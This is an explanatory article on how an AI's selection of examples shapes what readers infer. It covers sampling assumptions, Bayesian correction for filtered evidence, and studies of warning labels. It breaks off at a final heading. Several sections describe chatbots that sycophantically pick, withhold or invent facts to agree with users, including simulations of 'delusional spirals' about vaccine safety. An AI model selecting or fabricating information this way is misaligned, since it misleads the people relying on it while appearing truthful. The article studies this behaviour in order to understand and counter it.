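# Telling users how an AI chose its information, and whether they discount it correctly

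## What is a selection procedure, and why does it change what information means?

An AI system answering a question can draw on more material than it can show. The process that determines which facts, examples and arguments reach the reader is called the selection procedure, or selection rule. It may be a random draw, an editor's judgement, a search ranking, or habits that a language model learned in training. The reader seldom sees this procedure and has to make an assumption about it, called a sampling assumption. If that assumption is wrong, the information can mislead the reader even when every detail is true.

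Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether a certain diet works. The chatbot returns five stories, all true, of people who lost weight on the diet and kept it off.

Suppose the chatbot drew the five stories at random from complete records of everyone who tried the diet. Five successes would then be strong evidence that the diet works. A diet that works for nine people in ten would produce five successes about 59 percent of the time, while a diet that works for one person in ten would do so once in 100,000 draws of five. Five successes are therefore 59,049 times as likely with the better diet.

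Now suppose a company that sells the diet's cookbooks had the chatbot search the same records for successes. With thousands of records, it will find five whether the diet works for nine in ten people or for one in ten, so those five should not improve the reader's opinion of the diet.

Or suppose a dietitian chose the same five stories to show how people manage the diet in different circumstances, including a night-shift worker, a vegetarian and a parent cooking for four. The reader still learns nothing about how often the diet works, but can learn a good deal about how to follow it. The range of cases is also informative, because the dietitian chose them to cover different circumstances.

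The five stories are identical in all of these cases. A blind draw gives a representative sample, whose proportions match the whole population's except for chance differences. The seller and the dietitian both produce curated output, which is a set of items picked for a purpose. A reader who treats the seller's five stories as a blind draw commits selection neglect, the mistake of drawing conclusions from selected items as if they were a random sample.

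### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

Psychologists have studied sampling assumptions mostly through concept learning, in which a person sees a few examples of a category and must infer how far the category extends. They usually compare people's inferences with Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the learner's prior belief in a hypothesis h by the likelihood, P(d | h), the probability of seeing the examples d if h were true. That probability depends on how the examples arose. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish three possibilities.

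Under weak sampling, someone picks one of n objects at random, without regard to the concept, and then says truthfully whether it belongs. The likelihood is 1/n under every hypothesis that fits, so an example can rule out hypotheses but cannot help choose among those that remain.

Under strong sampling, someone draws the items at random from within the concept. The likelihood of each item becomes 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of things the concept covers. This favors smaller concepts, because a larger one would probably have produced more varied items.

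*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how much the selection procedure matters. A learner hears that dogs and wolves both produce a substance called leptine, and wonders whether only canines produce it (36 species), or all placental mammals (4,000), or all mammals (5,000). If dogs and wolves were picked at random, without regard to leptine, the three hypotheses remain equally likely, at one third each. If somebody drew the two animals from a list of leptine producers, the chance of getting that pair is 1/36 × 1/35 if only canines produce it and 1/5,000 × 1/4,999 if all mammals do. The first chance is about 19,837 times the second, and the learner should be about 99 percent sure that only canines produce leptine.

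The names "weak" and "strong" can be confusing, because which procedure is more informative depends on the question. Suppose all five dieters are men, and half of the people who try the diet are women. If the chatbot drew from a file of successes, the chance of getting five men would be 1 in 32 if the diet worked equally well for both sexes, so the reader has some reason to suspect that it works mainly for men. If the chatbot drew from all dieters, five men would be just as unlikely whether or not the diet worked equally well for both sexes, so the result has no bearing on whether women succeed. But the draw from all dieters is good evidence of how often the diet works, while the draw from the file of successes is no evidence of that.

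Pedagogical sampling brings in a knowledgeable helper who picks the most useful items. Shafto and colleagues write the helper's choice as

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

which means that the helper favours examples according to how firmly they would lead the learner to the correct hypothesis. The exponent α measures how strongly the helper does so. At zero the helper picks at random among true examples, and as α grows the choice narrows to the very best ones. The learner in turn applies Bayes' theorem with P_teacher as the likelihood. Since each rule contains the other, one solves the pair by repeated calculation until the answer stops moving. In the smallest example that Shafto and colleagues work through, three sets of labelled points fit the line segment that the teacher has in mind. Two of these sets also fit one rival segment each, and the remaining set fits no rival. A random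 draw would use every set a third of the time. A helper with α = 1 uses the unambiguous set half the time after one round of reasoning, and a learner who expects this can read more into the choice.

### Do people reason this way?

People do roughly take account of how examples were chosen, though less strongly than early results suggested. In one experiment by Shafto and colleagues, 73 students played a game about a hidden rectangle. Those in the role of teacher put most of the points marking the inside of the rectangle in its corners, where they are most useful. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, but learners who had chosen their own points did not. A program had laid out the points attributed to a teacher, so the experimenters' description was enough to produce the effect. In a later experiment on cause and effect, learners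 who had first taken a turn as teacher made all four of the inferences that the model predicts, while those who hadn't taken a turn made two. This suggests that people need some effort to infer why examples were chosen.

Who picks the examples can affect what people infer from them, even when the examples are nearly the same. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a companion study in which an experimenter pointed to a novel object and told a child, "This is a fep!" In one condition, the experimenter then labelled two more objects of the same narrow kind. In the other, the child had to find two more feps, with a sticker for getting both right, and cautiously chose two that looked like the first. Both groups ended with three similar feps. Children and adults who had watched the experimenter choose took "fep" to mean the narrow kind, while those who had chosen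 for themselves extended it to the broader category. They were right to do so, because the choices of someone guessing at a word's meaning give no information about how broadly it applies.

The original study was small, with 14 adults and 24 children. *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) reported five attempts to repeat it. All five found an effect in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant on their own, including a preregistered study that recruited 500 people. Pooling the old and new data gave an effect of about half a standard deviation, compared with roughly one and a half in the original adult study. So it does matter to people who chose the examples, but a designer who counts on the larger figure will overestimate how much.

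Hayes and colleagues told 184 adults how a set of animals had been selected. Half read that somebody had deliberately chosen the animals to illustrate the variety of living things with some property, and half read that a student had opened a book at random pages. Participants rated how likely it was that, say, all mammals share a property found in rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. Those who read about the random pages generalised further, as the theory predicts, with average ratings of 5.23 against 4.33 on a seven-point scale. Two details matter for anyone hoping to get the same effect with a notice on a screen. First, the experimenters backed up the description with extra items that looked either chosen or haphazard, and they note that this combination had worked better in earlier research than a description alone. Second, around 30 percent of those who read that the animals were deliberately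 chosen made little or no distinction between varied and narrow sets of evidence, although the theory says they should have made a large one.

The main finding of *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, by Navarro, Dry and Lee, is also that individuals differ. Most participants behaved as though some fraction of the items came from within the concept and the rest added nothing new, and that fraction varied widely from person to person. Such a compromise can be sensible. For example, if all five dieters posted on the same enthusiasts' forum, the fifth story adds less than the first.

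### Why readers suspect a purpose, and why AI can defeat the suspicion

Even infants consider how a sample was chosen. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) showed 15-month-olds an experimenter taking three blue balls from a box and squeezing each to make it squeak. When most of the balls in the box were blue, 80 percent of the infants then squeezed a yellow ball. When most were yellow, so that drawing three blue balls by chance was unlikely, only 33 percent did. With the mostly yellow box, the infants behaved as if the experimenter had deliberately picked balls that squeaked, though nothing in the experimenter's manner suggested it.

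Adults may carry the same habit into ordinary choices. In *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021) propose that people tend to treat a set of options offered by someone else as deliberately chosen, and to ask what the presenter intended. They report two experiments in which social cues of this kind shifted people's choices. This is a good default between people, because a friend who mentions five restaurants has usually left out others for a reason, and usually a helpful one.

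The default assumption is harder to justify with a chatbot. Developers train chat models partly on an approval reward, a signal based on how much people like an answer. If people like hearing that their plan will succeed, training can favour success stories (the sycophantic selection of examples). The user's wording may also affect the selection. Someone who asks how the diet has changed people's lives is asking for successes, perhaps without noticing. A sponsor may have told the system to favour the sponsor's meal plans. The written record may also already be skewed towards successes, because people who quit a diet after nine days have little reason to post about it.

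A selection made by these routes is purposeful in some loose sense, or at least not random, but it need not come from anyone who knows the diet's record and wants the reader to know it too. The answer still looks like a lesson, because it addresses the reader's own question in the second person and sets out the examples in order. The experiments above used human presenters, real or pretended, so we can only guess that readers trust software in the same way. The guess is reasonable because, in the rectangle game, a sentence about a teacher was enough to make people read a program's output as teaching.

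Some of the difficulty would remain even if the person choosing the information were honest and trying to help. The online textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes a study led by Rosie Aboody in which 20 people chose examples to teach a rule to 200 others, and only about half of the learners fully grasped it. Modelling suggested that the learners were considering more possible rules than the teachers had allowed for. Similarly, a dietitian who assumes everyone knows the diet often fails may choose five successes only to show technique, and a newcomer may take them as evidence of how often the diet works.

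### Two opposite errors

A reader can therefore go wrong by mistaking curated items for random ones, or random items for ones chosen to teach. Shafto and colleagues deliberately induced both mistakes in another experiment. They gave 28 students a set of 27 cards, each showing a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, with most lines near the middle of the range. The students picked three cards to teach somebody how the lengths were distributed. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line, whereas a random draw tends towards three medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three cards, either a teacher's choice or a random draw. The experimenters told some of them the truth about where the cards came from and told others the reverse. Everyone then rated how likely new lines were to belong to the same category.

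People who saw a teacher's cards but believed they were random generalised most broadly. If a random draw includes lines that short and that long, the category probably includes shorter and longer ones too. People who saw random cards but believed a teacher had chosen them generalised most narrowly, taking a chance cluster of lines for the full range of the category. The two correctly informed groups fell in between, in the order the model had predicted. The reported tests show that what people were told had an overall effect, but they don't establish that each group differed from the next.

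In the diet example, the familiar mistake is to conclude from five hand-picked successes that the diet nearly always works. A less discussed mistake can occur when the five stories are drawn at random. If none of the dieters happens to be over sixty, a 64-year-old reader who assumes that the chatbot chose each story to make a point may conclude that the diet is not for older people. Distrusting every example doesn't solve the problem, because the reader will then dismiss fair samples too. The reader's assumption about how the stories were chosen has to match the procedure actually used.

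Designers have several ways to bring the two together. They can have the system disclose its selection rule or label its output as sampled, curated or persuasive. They can add counterexamples and base rates, here the success rate among everyone who tried the diet. They can make representative sampling the default. Or they can change the training, rewarding a model for how accurate the learner's beliefs are afterwards instead of how much the learner liked the answer.

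## How far should an informed reader discount selected information?

Bayes' theorem gives an exact answer, provided the reader knows the selection rule. The reader multiplies prior beliefs by likelihoods and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The result is the Bayesian benchmark, against which researchers can compare what people actually conclude. It is easy to misdescribe what the reader has observed. Someone who reads five success stories has observed a chatbot, following some rule, presenting five successful dieters, which can have a very different probability from five dieters succeeding.

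Statisticians have worked on the problem since at least 1977, when Dawid and Dickey published *Likelihood and Bayesian Inference from Selectively Reported Data*. The AI theorist Yudkowsky described it informally in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). He imagines a "clever arguer" trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can leave facts out but can't say anything false. The essay then turns to a simpler case, in which a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

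The same report of three heads supports different conclusions depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker chose those three flips before tossing the coin, the chance that it favours heads is 89 percent. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 6 percent. If the speaker wanted to show three heads and would have taken any three, the chance is 59 percent, because even the coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten flips 70 percent of the time.

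### Putting the rule into the likelihood

The general formula adds one factor to Bayes' theorem:

P(h | shown, rule) ∝ P(h) × Σₓ P(x | h) × P(shown | x, rule)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "the diet works for half of those who try it", and x is a complete set of items that the selector might have had. P(x | h) is the probability of that set if h is true. The last factor is the probability that a selector holding x would show exactly what the reader saw. The sum runs over every x because the reader doesn't know which one the selector had. A reader who neglects selection skips the sum and treats the visible items as all there were. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes such a reader as interpreting the displayed values carefully but not considering what an empty slot might mean.

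In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) use a simple model in which the selection rule lets some items through and blocks others. Weak sampling, which blocks nothing, and strong sampling, which blocks everything outside the concept, are special cases.

### An urn with hidden draws

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, used an urn of 100 balls. Either 10, 40 or 60 were red, each equally likely, and the rest were blue. A computer drew five balls, returning each before the next draw. It showed every red ball, but showed each blue ball with a probability of only 0.1. Suppose the reader sees two red balls and nothing else.

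A reader who takes these for a random sample of two calculates the chance of seeing two reds as θ², where θ is the share of red balls. A reader who knows the rule calculates the chance of drawing two reds and three blues in five draws, with all three blues staying hidden. That chance is 10 × θ² × (1 − θ)³ × 0.9³, where 10 is the number of possible orders and 0.9 is the chance that each blue stays hidden.

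| Red balls in the urn | Chance of the display, read as a random sample | Resulting belief | Chance of the display, with the rule known | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.053 | 11% |
| 40% | 0.160 | 30% | 0.252 | 53% |
| 60% | 0.360 | 68% | 0.168 | 36% |

Knowing the rule cuts the belief in 60 percent nearly in half and makes 40 percent the most likely value. The reader trusts the red balls as much as before, but can now infer that the three missing balls were blue, because the computer shows every red. The reader can therefore reconstruct the whole sample and use all of it. The factor 0.9³ is the same in every row, so it makes no difference. The students who worked on this problem showed little sign of selection neglect when they knew the exact rule.

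When the screen shows only one red ball, the correct discount more than cancels the support that ball gives to 60 percent red. The four missing balls were blue, so belief in 60 percent falls from its starting value of 33 percent to 12 percent. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the same point about arguments. If a speaker shows only the best arguments available, a weak one is evidence against the speaker's case.

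All this depends on the reader knowing that the computer drew five balls. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the computer drew two balls or five. Two reds may now be a complete and honest report of two draws, and 60 percent is again the most likely value, with a probability of 53 percent. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, analyses this problem for a persuader with a large dataset, such as a drug company seeking approval. If the reader knows how much data the company holds, attempts to mislead fail because the reader can see how much is missing. Otherwise, a company with plenty of data can drop bad results until the rest looks like the full records of a smaller trial of a better drug. This also hurts honest companies with small trials, which show everything and still meet with suspicion. A notice that mentions the filter but not the number of cases searched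 therefore omits information the reader needs.

### When selection needs no discount

Selection does not always call for a correction. Senn (2008) discusses Dawid's argument that a Bayesian who has already taken all the data into account should reach the same conclusion about a quantity whether they chose it in advance or because the data made it look interesting. This at first seems to contradict everything above. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) gives Senn's example, in which a company tests many compounds whose true effects vary around zero with a variance of 1, and the trials add errors with a variance of 4. The best estimate of any compound's true effect is a fifth of the measured one, so a compound that measured 5 probably has an effect of about 1, even if somebody picked it for having the best result. The estimate already allows for the winner's good luck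 because it includes the reader's prior knowledge that most compounds do little.

The same work cites a finding by Mandel and Rinott that limits the argument. They compared experiments that each have their own probability of success with experiments that all share one, and found that selection changes the Bayesian answer when the probability is shared. If a chatbot looks through a hundred diets and presents the full record of the one that did best, a reader who knows how well diets usually work needs no further correction. But if it searches one diet's records for successes, the reader does need to correct for the selection, because all those dieters share the success rate that the reader wants to know.

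Selection can make evidence more accurate if the reader knows about it. Suppose a researcher takes five measurements with normally distributed errors and reports only the highest. That measurement overshoots the truth by 1.16 standard deviations on average, which an informed reader can subtract. The corrected figure has less than half the variance of a single measurement picked at random. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection* that whether selection helps depends on how the errors are distributed, and that for some distributions it makes the evidence worse even when the reader expects it.

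### When discounting recovers nothing

Selected success stories are usually weak evidence of how often something works, because one success looks much like another. Suppose a system searches the records of 1,000 dieters and shows five successes whenever it can find that many. If the diet works for half of all dieters, the system is practically certain to find five. If it works for 1 percent, there will be around ten successes, and the system will still find at least five 97 percent of the time. A reader is therefore only 1.03 times as likely to see five successes if the higher rate is true. A reader who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should raise the probability of the higher one from 50 percent to 50.7 percent. A reader who began the same way but took the stories for a random sample would think the higher rate 312.5 million times as likely as the lower one.

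The reader can learn a little from the display. A diet that works for one person in 1,000 would produce five successes only about 0.4 percent of the time, so the reader has good reason to doubt a rate that low. But the display gives the reader almost no help in telling apart rates between 1 and 50 percent, even with an honest, complete account of the selection rule. In the urn, each missing ball had to be blue. Here the system stops at five successes, so the 995 unseen cases could be nearly all failures or about half successes. Disclosing the rule warns the reader against a false conclusion, but somebody still has to supply the total number of successes.

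Published research has the same problem. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) calculates how often a biased reporter can find a statistically significant result for a treatment that does nothing. With 100 independent datasets to choose from and the usual 5 percent threshold, the reporter succeeds 99.4 percent of the time.

Readers also can't count on spotting the selection from the results themselves. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) gives an example in which true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. Journals publish each result with a probability equal to the chance that the true effect is positive, given that result. The published results then have the same distribution as honest reports from a world in which every effect is positive. Yet a third of them come from negative effects, and reading more results from those journals would not reveal this.

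### The reader who knows only that selection may occur

Most warnings would fall well short of giving a reader an exact rule. A notice might state that a chatbot tends to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and validating their opinions, but not how often. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users in this position in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They define a delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user grows more and more confident of something false.

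Their running example is whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, but the user starts out at 50 percent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, at random but in proportion to current belief. A user who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous will voice that view 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
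3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it picks the report that most supports the opinion the user has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user applies Bayes' theorem to the report, and the next round begins.

The number π measures how sycophantic the chatbot is. Chandra and colleagues tried eleven values from 0 to 1, with 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each. They counted a spiral as catastrophic if the user ever became at least 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous. For a user who trusts the chatbot, each fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so reaching that threshold takes twelve more facts suggesting that vaccines are dangerous than facts suggesting that they are safe.

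The naive user assumes that the chatbot chooses every fact impartially. The user reasons correctly from this false assumption, a mechanism that *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also describes. A fabricating chatbot, which may invent a fact if neither of the real ones suits, produces more catastrophic spirals than an impartial one even at π = 0.1. At π = 1 it deludes half of all users, because it confirms whichever opinion they voiced first. To test whether agreement, and not just falsehood, caused the spirals, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic fabricator at every π above zero.

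A strictly factual chatbot can only choose which of its two facts to report. If one headline reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other that a child had a severe allergic reaction, it tells a worried user about the child. This chatbot does less damage, but it still causes significantly more spirals than an impartial one when π is 0.1 or higher.

True facts can do this because, although only 40 percent of them point the wrong way, 64 percent of pairs contain at least one that does. When π = 1, a user who voices the false opinion hears support for it 64 percent of the time, while a user who voices the true opinion hears support for the false one 16 percent of the time. Once a user is more than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood, the next fact is more likely to strengthen that belief than to weaken it. An unlucky run that puts the false side three facts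 ahead is enough to push a user past that level.

The informed user knows exactly how the sycophantic and impartial replies arise, and is unsure only of π, which is how sycophantic the chatbot is. The user starts by treating all values of π as equally likely, then revises beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot together. On average, these users learn how sycophantic their chatbot is. If it is very sycophantic, they discount nearly everything it says, so their belief about vaccines stays close to 50 percent and they avoid delusion but learn little about vaccines.

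Some informed users still spiral. They do so significantly more often with the fabricating chatbot than with an impartial one when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declines from 0.6 upwards, because such constant agreement soon makes the chatbot's sycophancy obvious. With the factual chatbot, the excess begins at 0.2 and persists at high levels. The factual chatbot is more effective than the fabricating one at making informed users spiral, probably because, as Chandra and colleagues suggest, selection among true facts is harder to detect than invention. As a rough guide to real systems, they cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that measured sycophancy at 50 to 70 percent in a range of leading models.

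The rate of catastrophic spirals reaches 50 percent among naive users but stays below about 1.5 percent among informed users. Probability theory explains why the second figure is so small. Suppose that safe and dangerous vaccines are equally likely, and that users have the right model of the chatbot. When these users become 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, they are right 99 times for every time they are wrong. At best, they reach this belief in every case where vaccines are dangerous, so they can reach it in at most one in 99 cases where vaccines are safe. This ceiling of about 1 percent applies to the average over the levels of sycophancy that the users thought possible, and the rate can be somewhat higher at a particular level. No selection rule can raise the average above the ceiling as long as the users' model is right.

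The simulation gives stronger support for informing users than the paper's title suggests. Chandra and colleagues call the measure valuable but incomplete, and point out that small rates matter at scale because one in a thousand of a billion users is a million people.

### Bayesian persuasion

Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user to the judge in a well-known economic model. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with an example in which a prosecutor and a judge both think a defendant has a 30 percent chance of being guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction, and the judge wants the right verdict. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which tests to run and whom to question, but must by law report the outcome in full.

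If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this and puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50 percent in those 60 cases. The model assumes that a 50 percent chance is enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

The judge discounts the evidence correctly and so holds accurate beliefs. The judge's estimated probability of guilt is 50 percent in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, which averages to the original 30 percent, as Bayes' theorem requires. But the verdict is right in only 70 cases out of 100, and the judge could have done as well by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence. The prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as a fully revealing investigation would bring.

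The comparison with chatbots is inexact in two ways. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot hide a result once it is known, whereas the factual chatbot looks at two facts and withholds one. The prosecutor also always wants the same verdict, while the chatbot supports whatever the user has just said. In both models, though, someone who controls the selection can change how often people reach the threshold for acting, even when those people know what that person is doing.

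### What the simulation leaves out

Chandra and colleagues chose plausible parameter values rather than fitting them to data. They report that the overall pattern doesn't depend strongly on these values, though the rates do. In their model, the user considers one yes-or-no question, knows exactly how much each fact should count, and never consults a doctor, a friend or another website. The informed user also knows everything about the chatbot except one number, which is far more than any warning label could convey.

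They describe their ideal users as an upper limit on how well real people could resist spiraling. This limit holds only for people who try to learn from the chatbot. Someone who ignores it altogether will never spiral, but will also learn nothing from it.

Other researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. The model holds π fixed, but *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction, and spirals develop faster. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) worked from real chat logs. A model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the user mainly drives the delusion. Over time, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues' simulation does not include this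 effect, because its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion. But the logs are a selected sample from people who had shown delusional thinking, so they cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary conversations go the same way.

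## How can we measure whether people discount correctly?

Studies of labels and warnings seldom compare people's conclusions with the Bayesian benchmark. Most measure something easier, and they often fail to distinguish between noticing a label, remembering it, trusting the source less, and reaching a more accurate belief. Only the last of these shows that someone has discounted correctly.

People can accept a warning and still rely on what it warned them about. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fabricated video in which a local official seems to admit taking a bribe. In one experiment, 75 people first read that the video was a deepfake. Later, 52 of them agreed that it was, but 28 of those 52 still concluded from the video that the official was guilty. In another experiment, a general reminder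 that deepfakes exist made people less sure of the official's guilt but no more likely to think this video was fake. The official was fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some participants may have treated even a fake video as part of the story.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that AI disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust, and that some readers took them as a sign of honesty. When labels do have an effect, its size depends on what the researcher asks. In an experiment from *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels lowered the credibility of AI-made images by 0.34 standard deviations, belief in the claims the images implied by 0.25, and willingness to share the images by 0.11.

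### A discount index

A simple ratio measures how much of the right correction a reader has made:

discount index = (naive belief − stated belief) / (naive belief − Bayesian benchmark)

The naive belief is what a reader would conclude if they treated the items as a random sample. An index of 0 means the reader ignored the selection entirely, 1 means they discounted correctly, and anything above 1 means they discounted too much. In the urn problem with two red balls showing, the naive probability that the urn is 60 percent red is 67.9 percent, and the benchmark is 35.5 percent. A reader who says 50 percent has moved 17.9 of the required 32.4 points, for an index of about 0.55. A reader who says 20 percent has an index of 1.48.

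The index becomes unreliable when the naive belief and the benchmark are close together. If the computer shows four red balls and hides one blue, the naive belief is 83 percent and the benchmark is 77 percent. Someone who rounds to 80 percent then gets an index of 0.54, while someone who says 70 percent gets 2.1. If all five balls are red, nothing is hidden, so the naive belief equals the benchmark and the index is undefined (zero divided by zero).

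Individual answers can produce extreme scores in real data. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used a neglect score equal to 1 minus the discount index, and individual scores ranged from −21 to 12.7. Enke suspects this was partly because of typing mistakes and arithmetic errors. To limit the effect of extreme scores, Enke analysed medians and, separately, capped or dropped those scores. Another solution is to average a group's beliefs before calculating the ratio.

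An average can also hide how individuals reason. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone makes half the correction, or that half the group makes all of it and the rest make none. Enke's participants were closer to the second pattern, so researchers should report the whole distribution.

Another weakness is that the benchmark depends on what the reader believed beforehand. If a reader suspects from the start that the urn with 60 percent red is twice as likely as either of the others, the right answer after seeing two red balls is 52 percent. A reader who says 50 percent then has an index of 1.08 instead of 0.55. Experimenters can reduce this problem by stating the starting odds and checking that participants accept them. When they cannot, they can recalculate the benchmark under several assumptions, as *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) does in a study of how people revise their beliefs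 about an AI's accuracy. The choice of assumption can change the benchmark considerably. Suppose someone initially thinks an AI is right half the time and then sees it answer four questions correctly. Their new estimate should be 72 percent if the initial belief carries as much weight as five observations, but 58 percent if it carries as much weight as twenty.

A reader may also score well without thinking about the problem. One who gives each of the three urns a one-in-three chance gets an index of 1.07 when two red balls are showing, which looks almost perfect. The same answer scores 0.49 when one red ball is showing and 7.8 when four are. Researchers therefore need to vary the display before concluding that a reader understands it.

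### What readers must know before anyone can score them

An experimenter who knows the selection rule can always calculate a benchmark, but it is unfair to hold participants to it if they couldn't have worked it out. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) propose testing whether a perfectly rational person could have found the best answer from the information the study supplied. They examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in how people make decisions with AI assistance, and only 10 passed the test in at least one condition.

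To measure whether people discount correctly for selection, researchers need to tell participants the starting odds, the rules the chatbot might use to select information, and how the experimenter will score their answers. Participants who know only that a chatbot "may be selective" can still get the facts wrong, but researchers can't call their reasoning biased without specifying what participants should have inferred from that phrase.

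Hullman and colleagues also separate several reasons for a poor answer. The participant may have started from different odds, misread the display, updated incorrectly, or reported a belief badly. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to any of these. Any of the four could produce an index of 0.55, so the experiment needs comparison groups to tell them apart.

### Comparison groups

It is useful to compare participants with a control group that receives the same information without having to infer any of it. In Enke's experiment, a computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then chose which others to show, favouring numbers that agreed with the guess. In one round, a participant who had guessed "above" would see 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two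 missing numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70. The correct estimate was therefore 110, while the visible numbers alone averaged 130.

The control group saw the same four numbers and two 70s. Both groups had enough information to reach 110, but only the other group had to work out what was missing. The control group's answers were close to the benchmark, so difficulty with arithmetic alone cannot explain why the other group did worse.

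Clark and Lewandowsky made a different kind of control by drowning out the official's confession with slot machine noise. Viewers of this version rated his guilt at −0.29 on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who saw the deepfake without a warning rated it at 2.14, and those told that it was fake rated it at 0.62. If a known fake is no evidence, warned viewers should have given the same rating as viewers of the noisy video, so the warning produced about 63 percent of the reduction it should have. This figure is rough because each group had fewer than 50 people and a guilt rating is not a probability.

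Another group should see items that nobody has selected, to detect blanket distrust. Suppose the computer draws only two balls, both red, and shows both. The screen looks the same as when three blue balls were hidden, but the correct belief is now 68 percent. A reader who answers 36 percent in both cases has learned to distrust the display without taking account of the selection rule.

Blanket distrust is a risk, and it would look like success in a study that tested only false items. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these measures lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as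 AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false.

Studies should report both how well people tell good information from bad and how sceptical they are overall. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants, reports both measures. It finds that people discern true news from false well (an effect of 1.12 standard deviations), with a smaller lean towards scepticism (0.32). *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, warns that some of the scepticism in such studies may be an artefact of their design, for example when they contain more false items than true ones.

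### Asking for beliefs, confidence and choices

Paying for accuracy gives participants a reason to think and to report what they believe. Enke offered up to €18 for an estimate and deducted 0.2 times the squared error, so being off by 5 cost €5. When participants report probabilities, a penalty based on squared error is lowest on average if they report their true belief. Someone who is 70 percent sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent.

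Incentives can themselves introduce errors. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people who were told about a leading payment rule gave less truthful reports, shifted towards the middle of the scale. In the urn problem, a shift from 68 percent towards 50 percent would look like discounting. Experimenters may do better to tell people that honest answers pay best, without giving the formula. The control group would show whether any shift remains.

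Confidence ratings can show changes that answer choices alone don't show. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer two-option questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100 percent, before and after talking to a chatbot. A participant who keeps the same answer but drops from 90 to 55 percent has either learned something from the conversation or been misled by it.

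Choices are a cruder measure, but they show whether a change in belief matters in practice. Someone who bets on the 60 percent urn whenever they think its probability is above one half makes the same bet at 68 percent as at 52 percent. A label can therefore improve beliefs without changing any decisions, or change many decisions by moving beliefs slightly across a threshold.

Researchers should also test people again later. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes the "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message but no longer connect it with the reason to doubt it. A reader may discount five success stories on Monday and by Friday recall only that the diet worked for five people. *The continued influence effect and situation models* used a 45-minute delay. An experiment described by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, asked 984 people for their beliefs about products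 immediately after they read reviews and again a day later. The control group needs the same delay, because people forget the items as well as the warning.

### Why a smaller change of attitude is not enough

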